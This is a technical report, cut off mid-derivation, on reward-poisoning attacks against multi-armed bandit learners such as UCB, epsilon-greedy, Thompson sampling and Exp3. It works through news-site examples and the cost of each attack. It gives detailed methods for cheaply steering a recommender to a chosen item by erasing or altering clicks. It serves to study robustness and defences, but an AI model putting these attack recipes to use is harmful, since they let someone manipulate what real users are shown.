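# Corruption-Robust Regret Bounds and the Minimum Cost of Poisoning a Bandit Learner

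## Bandit learners, poisoned rewards and how the cost is counted

A multi-armed bandit problem models repeated choice under uncertainty. In each round, a learner picks one of several options and sees only that option's reward. Its goal is to collect as much reward as possible over many rounds. The name comes from a gambler facing a row of slot machines ("one-armed bandits") that look alike but pay differently. Clinical trials originally motivated the model, and websites now use bandit algorithms to choose advertisements, search results and news stories. Because these algorithms learn from the rewards they receive, an attacker who can falsify some of those rewards can influence their later choices, which is called reward poisoning.

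Jun, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, designed attacks on standard algorithms that need little falsification. Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018), in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*, designed an algorithm whose losses grow only in proportion to the amount of falsification. The two kinds of result constrain each other, because a guarantee that C units of falsification can do only so much harm also means that an attacker needs more than C units to do more.

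The running example is a news site that shows one article at each visit and records whether the visitor clicks. Li, Chu and colleagues (2010) treated Yahoo's front page this way in *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation*. On a dataset of more than 33 million events, their algorithm, which used information about each reader, got 12.5% more clicks than a standard bandit that ignored it. In Nieman Lab's *How The New York Times incorporates editorial judgment in algorithms* (2024), a data scientist at the Times reported that algorithms help program nearly half of the paper's home page, and that the ranking method is frequently a bandit, though editors can pin stories and override it. The example needs only the simpler kind of bandit, which treats all readers alike.

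### Arms, gaps and regret

Suppose the site has three articles and will get a million visitors. Article A would get a click from 30% of visitors, Article B from 20% and Article C from 10%. (Real click rates are far lower, but these keep the arithmetic simple.) The site does not know these percentages.

Each article is an arm, and K is the number of arms. The mean reward μ(a) of arm a is the share of visitors who would click on that article. The horizon T is the number of rounds, here a million. The gap Δ(a) is the difference between the best mean and the mean of arm a, so the gap is zero for A, 0.1 for B and 0.2 for C. The model assumes that every click is an independent draw with a probability that depends only on the article. *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms* (2010) treated something close to this as a reasonable approximation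 for Yahoo's visitors.

Regret is the reward that the learner loses by not always playing the best arm. If μ* is the best mean and a(t) is the arm in round t, then

Regret = T·μ* − [μ(a(1)) + μ(a(2)) + … + μ(a(T))].

Each round contributes μ* − μ(a(t)), which is the gap of the arm played in that round. Grouping the rounds by arm gives

Regret = sum over arms a of Δ(a) · n(a),

where n(a) is the number of times the learner plays arm a. If the site shows B 11,000 times and C 2,800 times, it loses 0.1 × 11,000 + 0.2 × 2,800 = 1,660 clicks, out of the 300,000 that A alone would have brought on average. So a bound on regret is really a bound on how often the learner plays inferior arms, and most of the theory of poisoning depends on that fact.

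The definition uses means rather than observed clicks because chance alone moves a total over T rounds by roughly √T, which would hide the much smaller quantities that good algorithms achieve (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012, *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*).

### How a learner keeps its regret low

A site that shows each article ten times and then settles on the leader may pick the wrong one, but if it keeps testing all three equally, most visitors will see a worse article. Good algorithms use the results so far to determine how much more testing each article needs, mainly by means of confidence intervals.

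Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, sets this up as follows. After n showings of an article, the site has an observed average. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average of independent draws can lie from its true mean, implies that the average is within

r = √(2 log T / n)

of the true click rate, except with a probability of at most 2/T⁴. Adding up the failure probabilities over all articles and all values of n still leaves at most 2/T². One can therefore suppose that every interval is correct at all times and ignore the rest. With a million visitors, r is about 0.53 after 100 showings, which is useless, and about 0.053 after 10,000.

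The upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm shows each article once, then always shows the one whose average plus r is highest. An article can score highly because visitors like it or because the site has barely tried it, and either is a good reason to show it. The analysis takes three steps and begins by supposing that the algorithm plays an inferior arm a.

1. The score of a is at least the score of the best arm, and the best arm's score is at least its true mean μ*.
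2. The average of a is at most μ(a) + r, so the score of a is at most μ(a) + 2r.
3. Hence μ* ≤ μ(a) + 2r, which means Δ(a) ≤ 2r.

Substituting for r and solving for n shows that the algorithm stops playing arm a after about 8 log T / Δ(a)² plays. For the news site this is roughly 11,000 showings of B and 2,800 of C, the figures used above. Each play adds Δ(a) to the regret, so one factor of the gap cancels and arm a contributes at most about 8 log T / Δ(a). An article almost as good as the best therefore adds more regret in total than a much worse one, because the site needs many more visitors to tell it apart from the best.

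Arm elimination achieves the same order of regret. The site shows all remaining articles in turn and drops an article as soon as the top of its interval falls below the bottom of another's. While B is in rotation, its interval must still overlap A's, so B's gap cannot be much larger than the current interval width. The number of plays then follows as before, with a larger constant. A dropped article never returns, which is harmless when the data are uncorrupted.

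The third standard algorithm, ε-greedy, uses no intervals. In round t it shows a random article with probability ε(t) and otherwise the article with the best average so far. If ε(t) stays constant, the site keeps showing random articles to a fixed share of its visitors, and regret grows in proportion to T. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi report that the remedy is to shrink ε(t) like K/(d²t) for some d below the smallest gap. The sum of 1/t over T rounds is about log T, so the number of random showings is logarithmic in T and the regret is of order K log T / d². However, the site's operator has to choose d without knowing the gaps, and performance degrades quickly when d is not close to the smallest gap.

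No algorithm that works on every problem can do much better than log T. Lai and Robbins proved in 1985 that any learner that plays inferior arms less often than any power of T on all problems must still play each of them a number of times at least proportional to log T. In the version that Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi prove for yes-or-no rewards, the leading term for Article B at a million visitors is about 540 showings, so the 11,000 from the simple UCB analysis is loose by a factor of about twenty.

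The bound log T / Δ becomes useless as the gap shrinks to zero, because it grows without limit while the possible loss shrinks. Even if the site showed B to everyone, it would lose only Δ·T clicks. The worst gap is the one at which these two limits are equal. For one rival article and a million visitors, that gap is about 0.01, and both limits are roughly 10,500 lost clicks. With K arms, Slivkins separates the arms with gaps above a threshold from those with gaps below it and balances the two groups in the same way, which gives a regret bound of order √(KT log T) whatever the gaps are.

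In the worst case, every learner's regret is at least on the order of √(KT). The proof uses problems in which one arm has a mean of (1 + ε)/2 and all the others have a mean of 1/2. Finding the better arm takes on the order of 1/ε² plays of each arm, so when ε is near √(K/T), the learner needs about all T rounds to find it. The MOSS algorithm attains √(KT) up to a constant factor, so the extra logarithm in the UCB bound is due to the algorithm, not the problem.

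All of this is clean regret: it assumes that every recorded click is real.

### The attacker and the order of play

An attacker could alter the clicks before the learner sees them. Jun and colleagues point out that large bandit systems are distributed, with one component choosing the article, another collecting the clicks and a third updating the algorithm. An intruder at the point where the system matches clicks to articles would see both and could change the click. The aim might be to show readers from one political camp only articles that reinforce their opinions, or to keep an important article from them. Lykouris and colleagues begin with click fraud, in which bots repeatedly trigger a competitor's advertisement without clicking it, so that it appears unpopular.

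What such an attacker can do depends on what they know when they commit to a change. A weak adversary commits to a round's changes before the learner draws its arm, while a strong adversary does so after seeing the arm and its reward. The table shows one round of each game, following Lykouris and colleagues for the weak adversary and Jun and colleagues for the strong one.

| | Weak adversary | Strong adversary |
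|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | The learner sets a probability for each arm. | The learner plays an arm. |
| Step 2 | Chance produces a true reward for every arm. | Chance produces a true reward for that arm. |
| Step 3 | The attacker sees these rewards and the probabilities, but not the arm, and sets an altered reward for every arm. | The attacker sees the arm and its reward, and sets an altered reward for it. |
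| Step 4 | The learner draws its arm and sees that arm's altered reward. | The learner sees the altered reward. |
| Cost of the round | The largest change to any arm | The change to the arm played |

Both attackers know everything that happened in earlier rounds. In both games, the total corruption C is the sum of the corruption in each of the T rounds. For the weak adversary, a round's corruption is the largest absolute change to any arm's reward, max over a of |altered reward of a − true reward of a|. For the strong adversary, it is |altered reward − true reward| for the arm the learner played.

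Papers name these adversaries differently. In *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks*, Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2024) call the weak adversary "medium" and use "weak" for one who ignores the learner's behaviour altogether. They also call the first game "corruption" and the second "attack". This report follows the usage of *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (2026). *Mixing Makes Markovian Contexts Cheap for Linear Bandits* (2026) describes the weak game in the same terms. The attacker may know the learner's policy and history but not its current action, and corruption is measured by the largest change over the available arms.

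The weak attacker in the table can alter the learner's observations in any way the strong attacker can, by preparing for each arm the altered reward that the strong attacker would have chosen for it. The strong attacker's advantage is in cost, because a change the weak attacker prepares for one arm counts toward its cost even when the learner plays another.

Suppose the learner shows Article A at random to one visitor in a hundred, and the attacker wants to erase every click that A receives. Over a million rounds, A appears about 10,000 times and gets about 3,000 clicks, so the strong attacker erases about 3,000 clicks. The weak attacker has to erase A's click in every round in which the visitor would have clicked on A if shown it, which is about 300,000 rounds. In Wang and colleagues' general version of this comparison, the cost of suppressing the best arm whenever it comes up can be as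 low as order log T for a strong attacker, depending on the algorithm, and proportional to T for a weak one.

That gap exists only because the learner randomises. UCB and arm elimination choose their next arm by a fixed rule, so an attacker who knows the rule and the history can predict the arm. Lykouris and colleagues note this weakness of deterministic algorithms. Against such algorithms, the weak attacker needs to alter only the predicted arm's reward, so it uses no more corruption than the strong attacker would.

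It is not always obvious which model fits a real case. The weak game suits a disturbance that is present whatever the learner chooses. Lykouris and colleagues give the example of building work that makes a restaurant less attractive for a few weeks. Their click-fraud example fits the weak game less well, because whoever runs the bots can see which advertisement appeared before deciding what the bot does.

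Some papers, such as *Taming the Monster Every Context* (2026), instead define the cost C as the number of rounds the attacker corrupts, regardless of the size of each change. For clicks, which are either 0 or 1, every change has size 1, so this number equals the total size of the changes. For rewards that vary continuously between 0 and 1, many small changes give a much larger C when it counts rounds than when it adds up the sizes of the changes.

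### What counts as success

In Jun and colleagues' setup, the attacker wants the learner to play an inferior arm, called the target. The attack succeeds if the learner plays the target T − o(T) times, in expectation or with high probability, where o(T) is any quantity whose ratio to T goes to zero as T grows. If the target is Article C, the least popular article on the site, a successful attack shows it to almost every visitor.

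Causing regret is a weaker achievement than a takeover. A successful attack with Article C as the target loses the site nearly 0.2 clicks per visitor, or close to 200,000 over the million, so success always causes regret proportional to T. But an attacker can also cause regret proportional to T without anyone seeing C, for example by making the site alternate between A and B, which loses it 50,000 clicks. Any lower bound on the corruption needed to cause regret on the scale of a takeover is therefore also a lower bound for the takeover itself. An attack that causes regret with little corruption, however, need not give the attacker control of anything.

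Regret here means regret on the true rewards, because the site loses real clicks rather than recorded ones. Lykouris and colleagues define regret on the altered rewards, which changes the total by at most a constant multiple of C.

If the total corruption C can reach T, the attacker can rewrite every click and no algorithm can protect the site. But a strong attacker can take over UCB with total corruption that grows only like log T. The remaining questions are how small C can be for a given amount of damage, and how much the site can raise that minimum by choosing a different learner.

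## Why any learner that learns fast can be steered cheaply

A strong attacker who wants the site to show Article C can make A and B look worse and leave C's clicks unchanged. Whenever the site shows A or B, the attacker erases enough clicks to bring that article's apparent click rate below C's 10%. C then looks like the best article, so the site's algorithm shows it to almost all visitors. The faster the algorithm finds the apparent best article, the fewer clicks the attacker has to erase.

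### The cost of the oracle attack

Jun and colleagues call this the oracle attack when the attacker already knows the true means. The attacker picks a margin ε > 0 and, on every play of a non-target arm a, subtracts

max(μ(a) − μ(target) + ε, 0)

from the reward. An arm that already lies ε or more below the target needs no change. The learner sees only the altered rewards, so it faces an ordinary bandit problem in which the target is the best arm and every other arm has a gap of at least ε.

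Suppose the learner's expected regret over T rounds is at most R(T) on every bandit problem. The bound therefore holds on the altered problem, with regret measured on the altered means. The attacker's expected cost follows from this bound in three steps.

1. Each play of a non-target arm adds at least ε to the altered regret, which is at most R(T) in total. The learner therefore plays non-target arms at most R(T)/ε times.
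2. Each of those plays costs the attacker at most the largest subtraction. That is Δ(target) + ε, where Δ(target) is the target's gap in the true problem.
3. Plays of the target cost nothing. Hence C ≤ R(T) · (1 + Δ(target)/ε).

The attack cost is therefore at most the clean regret times a factor that depends on the gaps. If the attacker can set ε equal to Δ(target), the cost is at most 2R(T). An attacker can take control of a learner with logarithmic regret at a cost of order log T. If the learner guarantees only √(KT log T) regret, the attack may cost more, but the cost is still a vanishing fraction of T.

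The argument works only if the guarantee holds on every problem, including the one the attacker makes up. A site that always showed A would be immune to poisoning because it ignores the data, and it would have no regret while A is the best article. But if another article were better, the site would lose clicks in proportion to T.

Clicks on the news site are 0 or 1, so the attacker cannot subtract a fraction of a click. They can instead erase each click with a fixed probability, which makes the expected change per showing equal to the reduction in the mean. With ε = 0.05, the attacker must erase five in six of A's clicks and three in four of B's to bring both click rates down to 5%. The UCB analysis bounds the showings of A and B at 8 log T / ε² each, or about 44,000 in a million rounds, so the attacker erases up to about 17,700 clicks in total.

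The attacker erases fewer clicks in total by erasing every click on A and B. The margin is then C's full 10%, so the limit drops to about 11,000 showings of each article, and the attacker erases at most about 5,500 clicks. The number of clicks erased per showing grows only in proportion to the reduction in click rate, while the number of showings falls with the square of the margin. The learner shows C to about 978,000 of the million visitors.

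Rangi, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification*, analysed this cruder attack for rewards between 0 and 1. It needs no knowledge of the means. If the learner's clean regret is of order (log T)^p / Δ^q for each inferior arm, the attack costs at most order

(K − 1) · (log T)^p / μ(target)^(q+1).

The target's own mean replaces the gap because every other arm now has a mean of zero, and the extra power comes from dividing by the margin in step 1. They also proved that an attacker needs total corruption of at least order log T to cause regret proportional to T against UCB, so for rewards in this range the upper bound has the right order in T.

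When rewards have no lower bound, the attacker can keep the total cost below the upper bound. UCB plays an arm with gap ε about 1 + (log T)/ε² times, up to constants. Jun and colleagues calculated that an attacker who knows T should choose ε of order √(log T), so that UCB plays each non-target arm only a constant number of times. The total cost is then of order K√(log T).

A similar limit applies when each option has d numerical features and its mean reward is a linear function of them. *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) proves that if an algorithm's clean regret is at most R on every such problem, then corruption of order R/d is enough to cause regret proportional to T. Algorithms with lower clean regret therefore tolerate less corruption, and against a strong attacker this is true even of algorithms designed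 for robustness.

### Raising the target, or lowering everything by a fixed amount

Jun and colleagues point out that adding fake clicks to C until it looks better than A takes a lot of corruption, because a successful attack makes the learner show C in nearly every round, and the attacker would have to corrupt nearly every one. Lifting C from 10% to just above A's 30% takes about 0.2 fake clicks per showing, or close to 200,000 over a million visitors, compared with the 5,500 erased clicks above. If the site ranks articles by their average, the attacker also couldn't stop halfway, because C's genuine visitors would pull its average back towards 10%. Lowering the other arms' averages takes much less corruption because the learner soon stops playing those arms.

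An attacker who does not know the means might try subtracting the same constant from every non-target reward. Jun and colleagues showed that against a learner with logarithmic regret, this succeeds if and only if the constant exceeds the largest lead that any arm has over the target. When the target is C, the largest lead is A's, at 0.2. If the attacker subtracts only 0.15, B falls to 5%, but A falls to 15% and still beats C. The site keeps showing A to almost everyone, even though the attacker subtracts 0.15 clicks per visitor, nearly 150,000 in all.

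Too large a constant can also waste effort, depending on the learner. Jun and colleagues bound the total reward reduction in a successful constant attack by the constant times log T, up to a factor. Against UCB, a larger constant also widens the margin and reduces the number of plays the attacker has to alter, as in the example where erasing everything required less total reduction. An ε-greedy learner makes its random plays on a schedule that does not depend on the rewards, so every extra unit of reduction on those plays adds to the total.

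### Estimating the gaps during the attack

Liu and Shroff (2019), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, removed the need to know or guess the means. The attacker sees each true reward before altering it and can therefore keep honest averages that the learner never sees. After n plays of an arm, its true mean lies within

β(n) = √( (2σ²/n) · log(π²Kn² / 3δ) )

of the honest average, where σ is a bound on the size of the noise. With probability at least 1 − δ, this holds for all arms and all rounds at once. When the learner plays a non-target arm a, the attacker subtracts the largest lead over the target that is consistent with these intervals:

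max( average(a) − average(target) + β(n(a)) + β(n(target)), 0 ).

Liu and Shroff call this ACE, for "adaptive attack by constant estimation". It computes confidence intervals much as UCB does, but the attacker uses them to decide how much to subtract.

While the intervals are correct, the subtraction is always larger than the true lead. It exceeds that lead by at most 2β(n(a)) + 2β(n(target)), and since β is largest after a single play, the excess is never more than 4β(1). Their theorem covers any learner whose regret is of order log T with probability at least 1 − δ, for δ below one half. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, the learner plays the target T − o(T) times and the total cost is at most of order

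sum over non-target arms a of [ max(μ(a) − μ(target), 0) + 4β(1) ] · log T.

The attacker does not have to know which algorithm the learner runs.

Liu and Shroff tested ACE on ε-greedy, UCB and Thompson sampling, which draws a plausible mean for each arm at random and plays the arm with the highest draw. They used two arms with true means of Δ and 0, and the second was the target. The noise was Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.1, and they ran 100 trials of 100,000 rounds for each of several values of Δ. ACE got the learners to play the target arm in almost every round, with an attack cost that grew roughly like log T and rose with Δ. The attack cost was highest for UCB, because it keeps returning to arms that look inferior. Jun and colleagues had built separate attacks for UCB and ε-greedy. ACE had a much higher attack cost than theirs against UCB and a slightly higher one against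 ε-greedy.

The theorem has weaker support than the experiment. Garcelon, Tarbouriech and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Linear Contextual Bandits*, objected that ACE changes the size of its subtraction as the estimates improve. The learner then sees rewards whose means drift, and a guarantee proved for fixed means may not hold. Also, as the intervals narrow, the subtraction approaches the arm's lead over the target, so the altered arm ends up barely below the target, without the fixed margin ε that step 1 of the cost argument needs.

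Both problems can be fixed. Rangi and colleagues analysed a variant that subtracts twice the estimated lead, which pushes each better arm at least as far below the target as it had been above it. This restores the margin, although the means still drift. Garcelon and colleagues removed the drift by replacing every non-target reward with fresh random noise of mean zero, which is below every true mean in their model. The learner then faces an ordinary bandit problem with fixed means, and they proved that the attack steers any learner with sublinear regret at a sublinear cost. The attack is also hard to detect without prior knowledge of the rewards, since nothing in the data looks irregular. The general result therefore holds for bounded rewards, whether or not the proof for ACE is correct.

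### Learners built for adversarial rewards

Some bandit algorithms are designed for any sequence of rewards, even one an adversary chose in advance, rather than only for random draws with fixed means. Their regret is measured against the best single arm for that sequence. The standard example is Exp3, which picks an arm at random each round, shifts probability away from arms that do badly, and keeps regret to order √T (ignoring logarithmic factors and the number of arms).

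A fast learner's regret guarantee applies to the rewards it receives, so it still holds when an attacker falsifies them to make a target arm best. *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* (Ma and Zhou, 2023) uses this against any learner whose regret over T rounds is at most M·T^α, for a constant M and some 1/2 ≤ α < 1. The attacker sets every non-target reward to zero and leaves the target's rewards alone. If the target always earns at least ρ > 0, each non-target play adds at least ρ to the regret measured on the altered rewards. The learner therefore makes at most M·T^α/ρ such plays. Each play requires a change of at most 1, so the attack's cost, meaning the total change in rewards, has the same upper bound. The argument also holds when mean rewards drift, because the guarantee does not assume fixed means.

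If the target earns nothing for long stretches, setting its rivals' rewards to zero produces only a tie. Ma and Zhou's general attack therefore also raises the target's reward to a small floor, such as t^(−s) in round t, which shrinks towards zero so that the total raise grows more slowly than T. With regret T^α and a margin of about T^(−s), the learner plays non-target arms on the order of T^(α+s) times, while the raises add up to order T^(1−s). These orders are equal when s = (1 − α)/2, which gives a total attack cost of order T^((1+α)/2). For Exp3 this is T^(3/4), with a floor of 0.1 in round 10,000 and about 0.03 in round one million.

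They simulated two arms with constant rewards and averaged the results over ten trials. The target arm's reward was 0.5 in some simulations and 0 in others, while the other arm's was always 1. They attacked Exp3 and ExpRb, a version of Exp3 that takes an assumed limit on the corruption and learns more cautiously when that limit is higher. The table gives the results at a million rounds.

| Target's true reward | Learner | Rounds spent on the target | Attack cost |
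|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Exp3 | 98.5% | 14,500 |
| 0.5 | ExpRb, assumed limit 1,000 | 98.3% | 17,300 |
| 0.5 | ExpRb, assumed limit about 16,000 | 89.7% | 103,000 |
| 0.5 | ExpRb, assumed limit about 250,000 | 63.2% | 368,000 |
| 0 | Exp3 | 92.4% | 114,000 |
| 0 | ExpRb, assumed limit 1,000 | 89.7% | 140,000 |
| 0 | ExpRb, assumed limit about 16,000 | 66.5% | 362,000 |
| 0 | ExpRb, assumed limit about 250,000 | 50.7% | 515,000 |

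Without an attack, Exp3 played the target in 1.5% of rounds in the easier problem and 0.8% in the harder one. The attack cost rises with the limit ExpRb assumes, which is consistent with the ceiling because ExpRb's regret bound grows in proportion to that limit. These runs do not contradict ExpRb's guarantee, because the attack cost exceeded the assumed limit in every run.

Ma and Zhou also proved a lower bound for attackers who do not know the algorithm. Any attack that takes over every learner with regret of order T^α must change the rewards by a total of at least order T^α against some of them. Their example is Exp3 with a small learning rate η, of order T^(−α), and a best arm that always earns a reward of 1. Exp3 reduces an arm's probability only when the arm's observed reward is below 1, and each unit of expected shortfall lowers the expected probability by at most η. Reducing the best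 arm's probability from its initial 1/2 to nearly zero therefore requires a total shortfall of about 1/(2η), which is of order T^α. The attacker has to create all of this shortfall because the arm's true reward is always 1.

This lower bound matches the cost of the easier attack up to a constant. It is lower than the general attack's cost of T^((1+α)/2), and Ma and Zhou left closing that gap as an open problem. The bound applies to an attacker who must be able to steer every learner with regret of order T^α, so some of those learners may cost less to attack.

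With adversarial rewards, a takeover need not cause much regret. Ma and Zhou give the example of two products with equal click rates, where one seller wants the site to show only their product. The site loses no clicks by showing only that product, so a guarantee of low regret does not protect the other seller.

### What the attacker must be able to do

In all of these attacks, the attacker sees the arm before committing to a change. A weak attacker, who does not, would need far more corruption against a learner that randomises, as in the earlier example of erasing Article A's clicks.

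The attacker must also be able to lower rewards far enough. Jun and colleagues put no limit on the size of a subtraction, and ACE relies on this at first. For three articles, with σ = 1/2 for clicks and δ = 0.05, β(1) is about 1.6, so the first subtractions are larger than a whole click. On a real site, the attacker would instead have to erase every click on A and B, which works as long as C gets some clicks.

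Even an attacker who can lower rewards without limit may fail if lowering one option's reward also changes the learner's estimate of the target. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (2026) covers linear Markov decision processes, in which a learner makes several decisions in a row and rewards depend linearly on shared features. It proves that for some targets, no attack of sublinear cost can take over a particular learner with sublinear regret. The attacker in *Beyond Reward Suppression* (2026) can only add fake records to the learner's data before it starts. Each record's reward must be in the valid range, and the cost is the number of records added.

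## The exact price of taking over UCB, ε-greedy and Thompson sampling

The attacks described so far work against any fast learner because they don't depend on how it chooses its arms. An attacker who knows the learner's rule can often succeed with less corruption. Attacks tailored to UCB, ε-greedy and Thompson sampling now exist, along with proofs that no attack on these learners can succeed with much less. These results assume a strong adversary who may change a reward by any amount. Clicks cannot fall below zero, so the examples here use continuous rewards with noise of standard deviation σ.

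### Keeping UCB's averages apart

Jun and colleagues attacked a version of UCB that gives each arm the score

average + 3σ√(log t / n),

where n is the number of times the learner has played the arm before round t. The second term, the bonus, rises slowly while an arm waits and drops each time the learner plays it.

UCB plays every arm once in the first K rounds, and the attacker leaves those rounds alone. After that, the attacker acts only when the learner plays a non-target arm a, and subtracts the smallest amount that achieves

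average(a) ≤ average(target) − 2β(n(target)) − Δ0.

Here β is the confidence width from Liu and Shroff's attack, and Δ0 is a margin the attacker chooses. The attacker needs to know σ but not the true means or the horizon. The condition applies to the learner's average, so the attacker subtracts nothing in rounds when earlier subtractions still keep that average low enough.

The 2β term allows for a fall in the target's average as more of its uncorrupted rewards come in, since arm a's average has to stay at least Δ0 below the target's until the learner next plays a. As long as the confidence intervals hold, the target's average stays within β of its true mean. Because β shrinks as plays accumulate, the average can fall by at most twice the current β.

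A limit on the number of plays follows in three steps.

1. UCB returns to arm a only when a's score is at least the target's. The average of a is at least Δ0 lower, so its bonus must be at least Δ0 higher.
2. The target's bonus is positive, so 3σ√(log t / n(a)) > Δ0.
3. Solving for n(a) gives n(a) < (9σ²/Δ0²) log t.

The return itself adds one play, and rounding up to cover the opening rounds gives a limit of

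N = 2 + (9σ²/Δ0²) log T

plays for each non-target arm. This is the ordinary UCB analysis with the attacker's margin in place of the true gap.

The total subtracted from arm a is the number of plays times the distance between its honest average and its altered one. That distance is at most lead(a) + Δ0 + 4β(n(a)), where lead(a) is the amount by which a's true mean exceeds the target's, or zero if it does not. Adding up the arms gives Jun and colleagues' theorem. For T ≥ 2K and δ ≤ 1/2, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner plays the target in all but (K − 1)N rounds, and the attack cost is at most

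N · [sum over non-target arms a of (lead(a) + Δ0)] + (K − 1) · σ · √(32 N log(π²KN² / 3δ)).

### A worked example, and the choice of margin

For two arms with a gap of 1, σ = Δ0 = 0.1, ten million rounds and δ = 0.05, log T is about 16.12, so N is 2 + 9 × 16.12, or about 147. The first term of the bound is 147 × 1.1, or about 162, and the second is about 26. The attack therefore costs at most about 188 with probability at least 95%.

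The learner plays the target in at least 9,999,853 rounds and loses 1 unit of reward in each. Its regret is close to ten million, or more than 50,000 per unit of corruption.

A margin of 0.1 is a poor choice, though. The table evaluates the same theorem for larger ones.

| Margin Δ0 | Limit on non-target plays | Limit on attack cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 147 | 188 |
| 0.2 | 38 | 58 |
| 0.4 | 11 | 21 |
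| 1.2 | 3 | 9 |
| 5 | 2 | 14 |

As with the erased clicks, widening the margin at first reduces the total subtracted, because the drop in the number of plays outweighs the larger subtraction on each play. Once the learner hardly ever returns to the arm, widening the margin further only increases the total.

As in the oracle attack, the best margin grows like √(log T). Jun and colleagues showed that this margin gives an attack cost of order Kσ√(log T), apart from factors of log log T and a term in the leads that does not grow with T. An attacker who has to estimate the means therefore needs hardly more corruption than one who knows them, but this attacker has to know T. A margin chosen for ten million rounds eventually becomes too small if the learner keeps running, because UCB's bonus keeps growing and the learner starts to return to the other arms. Jun and colleagues left open whether an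 attacker who does not know T could achieve the same attack cost.

The simulated attack used two arms with Gaussian rewards and ran for 100 trials of ten million rounds each. In the reported run, UCB played the target arm in all but 2 rounds, compared with 156 plays of that arm without the attack. The gap between the arms in that run was probably about 0.1, since the clean UCB analysis gives about 145 target plays for a gap of that size. The regret under attack would then have been closer to one million than ten million. One of the two non-target plays fell in the opening rounds, which the attacker leaves alone, so the attack needed to alter only one reward.

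That first alteration has a larger effect than the margin alone would suggest, because the allowance 2β is largest when the learner has played the target only once (about 0.62 for σ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05). The attacker therefore pushes the other arm's average far down at the start, and UCB does not play that arm again for a long time. The simulated costs followed this pattern, rising sharply early on and slowly afterwards.

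### The attack on ε-greedy

Because ε-greedy has no bonus to outweigh, Jun and colleagues dropped the margin and kept only

average(a) ≤ average(target) − 2β(n(target))

after each play of a non-target arm a. While the honest averages stay within β of their means, the learner then plays the target in every non-random round. The attacker has no influence over the random rounds, so this is as much control as anyone can have over this learner.

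The number of non-target plays therefore depends only on the schedule of random exploration. If the learner explores with probability ε(t) = cK/t, each arm gets about c log T random plays. Up to constants and factors of log log T, the attack cost is at most

[sum of the leads] · log T + σK√(log T).

The noise adds only a √(log T) term here. Against UCB with a margin of order σ, it adds σK log T.

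The simulation used two arms, ε(t) = 1/t, and 1,000 trials. With the gap and noise both set to 0.1, the learner played the target arm in 9,994 of the first 10,000 rounds under attack and in 6 without it. Each arm is played once at the start and about five more times through random exploration, which accounts for the 6 plays of the target without the attack and the 6 plays of the other arm under it.

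### A margin that grows with every play

Zuo (2020), in *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits*, settled the question of the unknown horizon by letting the margin depend on how often the learner has come back to the arm. The attacker's condition becomes

average(a) ≤ average(target) − 2β(n(target)) − 3σ · exp(n(a)).

The margin is about 8σ after the first play of a, 22σ after the second and 60σ after the third. UCB's bonus is at most 3σ√(log t), however few plays an arm has had. The margin reaches this bound when exp(n(a)) = √(log t), or n(a) = ½ log log t. From then until round t, UCB does not play the arm again.

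So the learner plays each non-target arm at most ½ log log T times, rounded up. For any horizon between about 1,600 and 5 × 10²³ rounds, that number is 2. Rounding up can push the last margin past the ceiling by a factor of at most e, so each of these few plays costs at most about the arm's lead plus a multiple of σ√(log T). Ignoring factors of log log T, the total cost is of order

Kσ√(log T) + [sum of the leads].

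The attacker does not need to guess T, because the margin rises only when the learner pulls a non-target arm again. If UCB stops pulling those arms, the attacker adds no further corruption.

### Thompson sampling

The 2024 version of the paper, Zuo's *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on Stochastic Bandits and Defenses with Smoothed Responses*, extends the method to Thompson sampling. In the form it studies, the learner draws a value for each arm from a normal distribution centred on the arm's average reward, with variance 1/n after n plays of that arm.

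Nothing caps a normal draw the way 3σ√(log t) caps UCB's bonus, so an arm with a very low average could still win by luck. But with probability at least 1 − δ, no draw up to round t strays from its average by more than

√(2 log(π²Kt² / 3δ)),

which also grows like √(log t). The attacker therefore adds a constant to the margin and uses 4 exp(n(a)) in place of 3σ exp(n(a)). Once the margin is more than twice the largest likely deviation, arm a cannot beat the target, and the limit of ½ log log T plays, rounded up, holds again. The cost is of order K√(log T) plus the sum of the leads plus K(σ + 1)√(log K), again ignoring factors of log log T.

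The √(log T) term in this bound has no factor of σ, because the spread of the learner's draws does not depend on the reward noise. Thompson sampling should therefore cost more to attack than UCB when reward noise is low, and less when it is high. Zuo's simulations, which used two arms with Gaussian rewards over a million rounds, are consistent with this. The table gives the average attack cost for a gap of 1.

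| Noise σ | UCB, fixed margin | UCB, exponential margin | Thompson sampling, exponential margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 129.4 | 2.4 | 13.9 |
| 1 | 241.7 | 15.9 | 19.7 |
| 2 | 367.6 | 30.7 | 25.0 |

The fixed-margin column shows Jun and colleagues' attack. At σ = 0.1, its costs for gaps of 0.1, 1 and 2 were 23.6, 129.4 and 247.3, which fit about 118 altered plays with a margin of 0.1. The theorem's limit at a million rounds is 126, so with a small margin the attack costs almost the full amount the theorem allows.

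The 2.4 in the next column is the approximate size of one alteration, the sum of 1 for the gap, 0.8 for the first exponential margin and 0.6 for the allowance 2β.

### How little an attacker can spend

Zuo also proved the first lower bound on the cost of attacking UCB. The proof uses the last round t in which the learner plays the target. If the attack has succeeded, t is late in the run and the learner has played the target nearly t times, so the target's bonus is close to zero and the average of its uncorrupted rewards is close to its true mean. Raising the target's average noticeably would require a large total change to the rewards, because the average covers nearly t plays.

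The best arm must therefore have scored no higher than the target's mean, even with its bonus. Suppose the learner has played it n times. Its honest average is at least μ* − β(n), so the attacker must have subtracted at least about

n · [Δ + 3σ√(log t / n) − β(n)],

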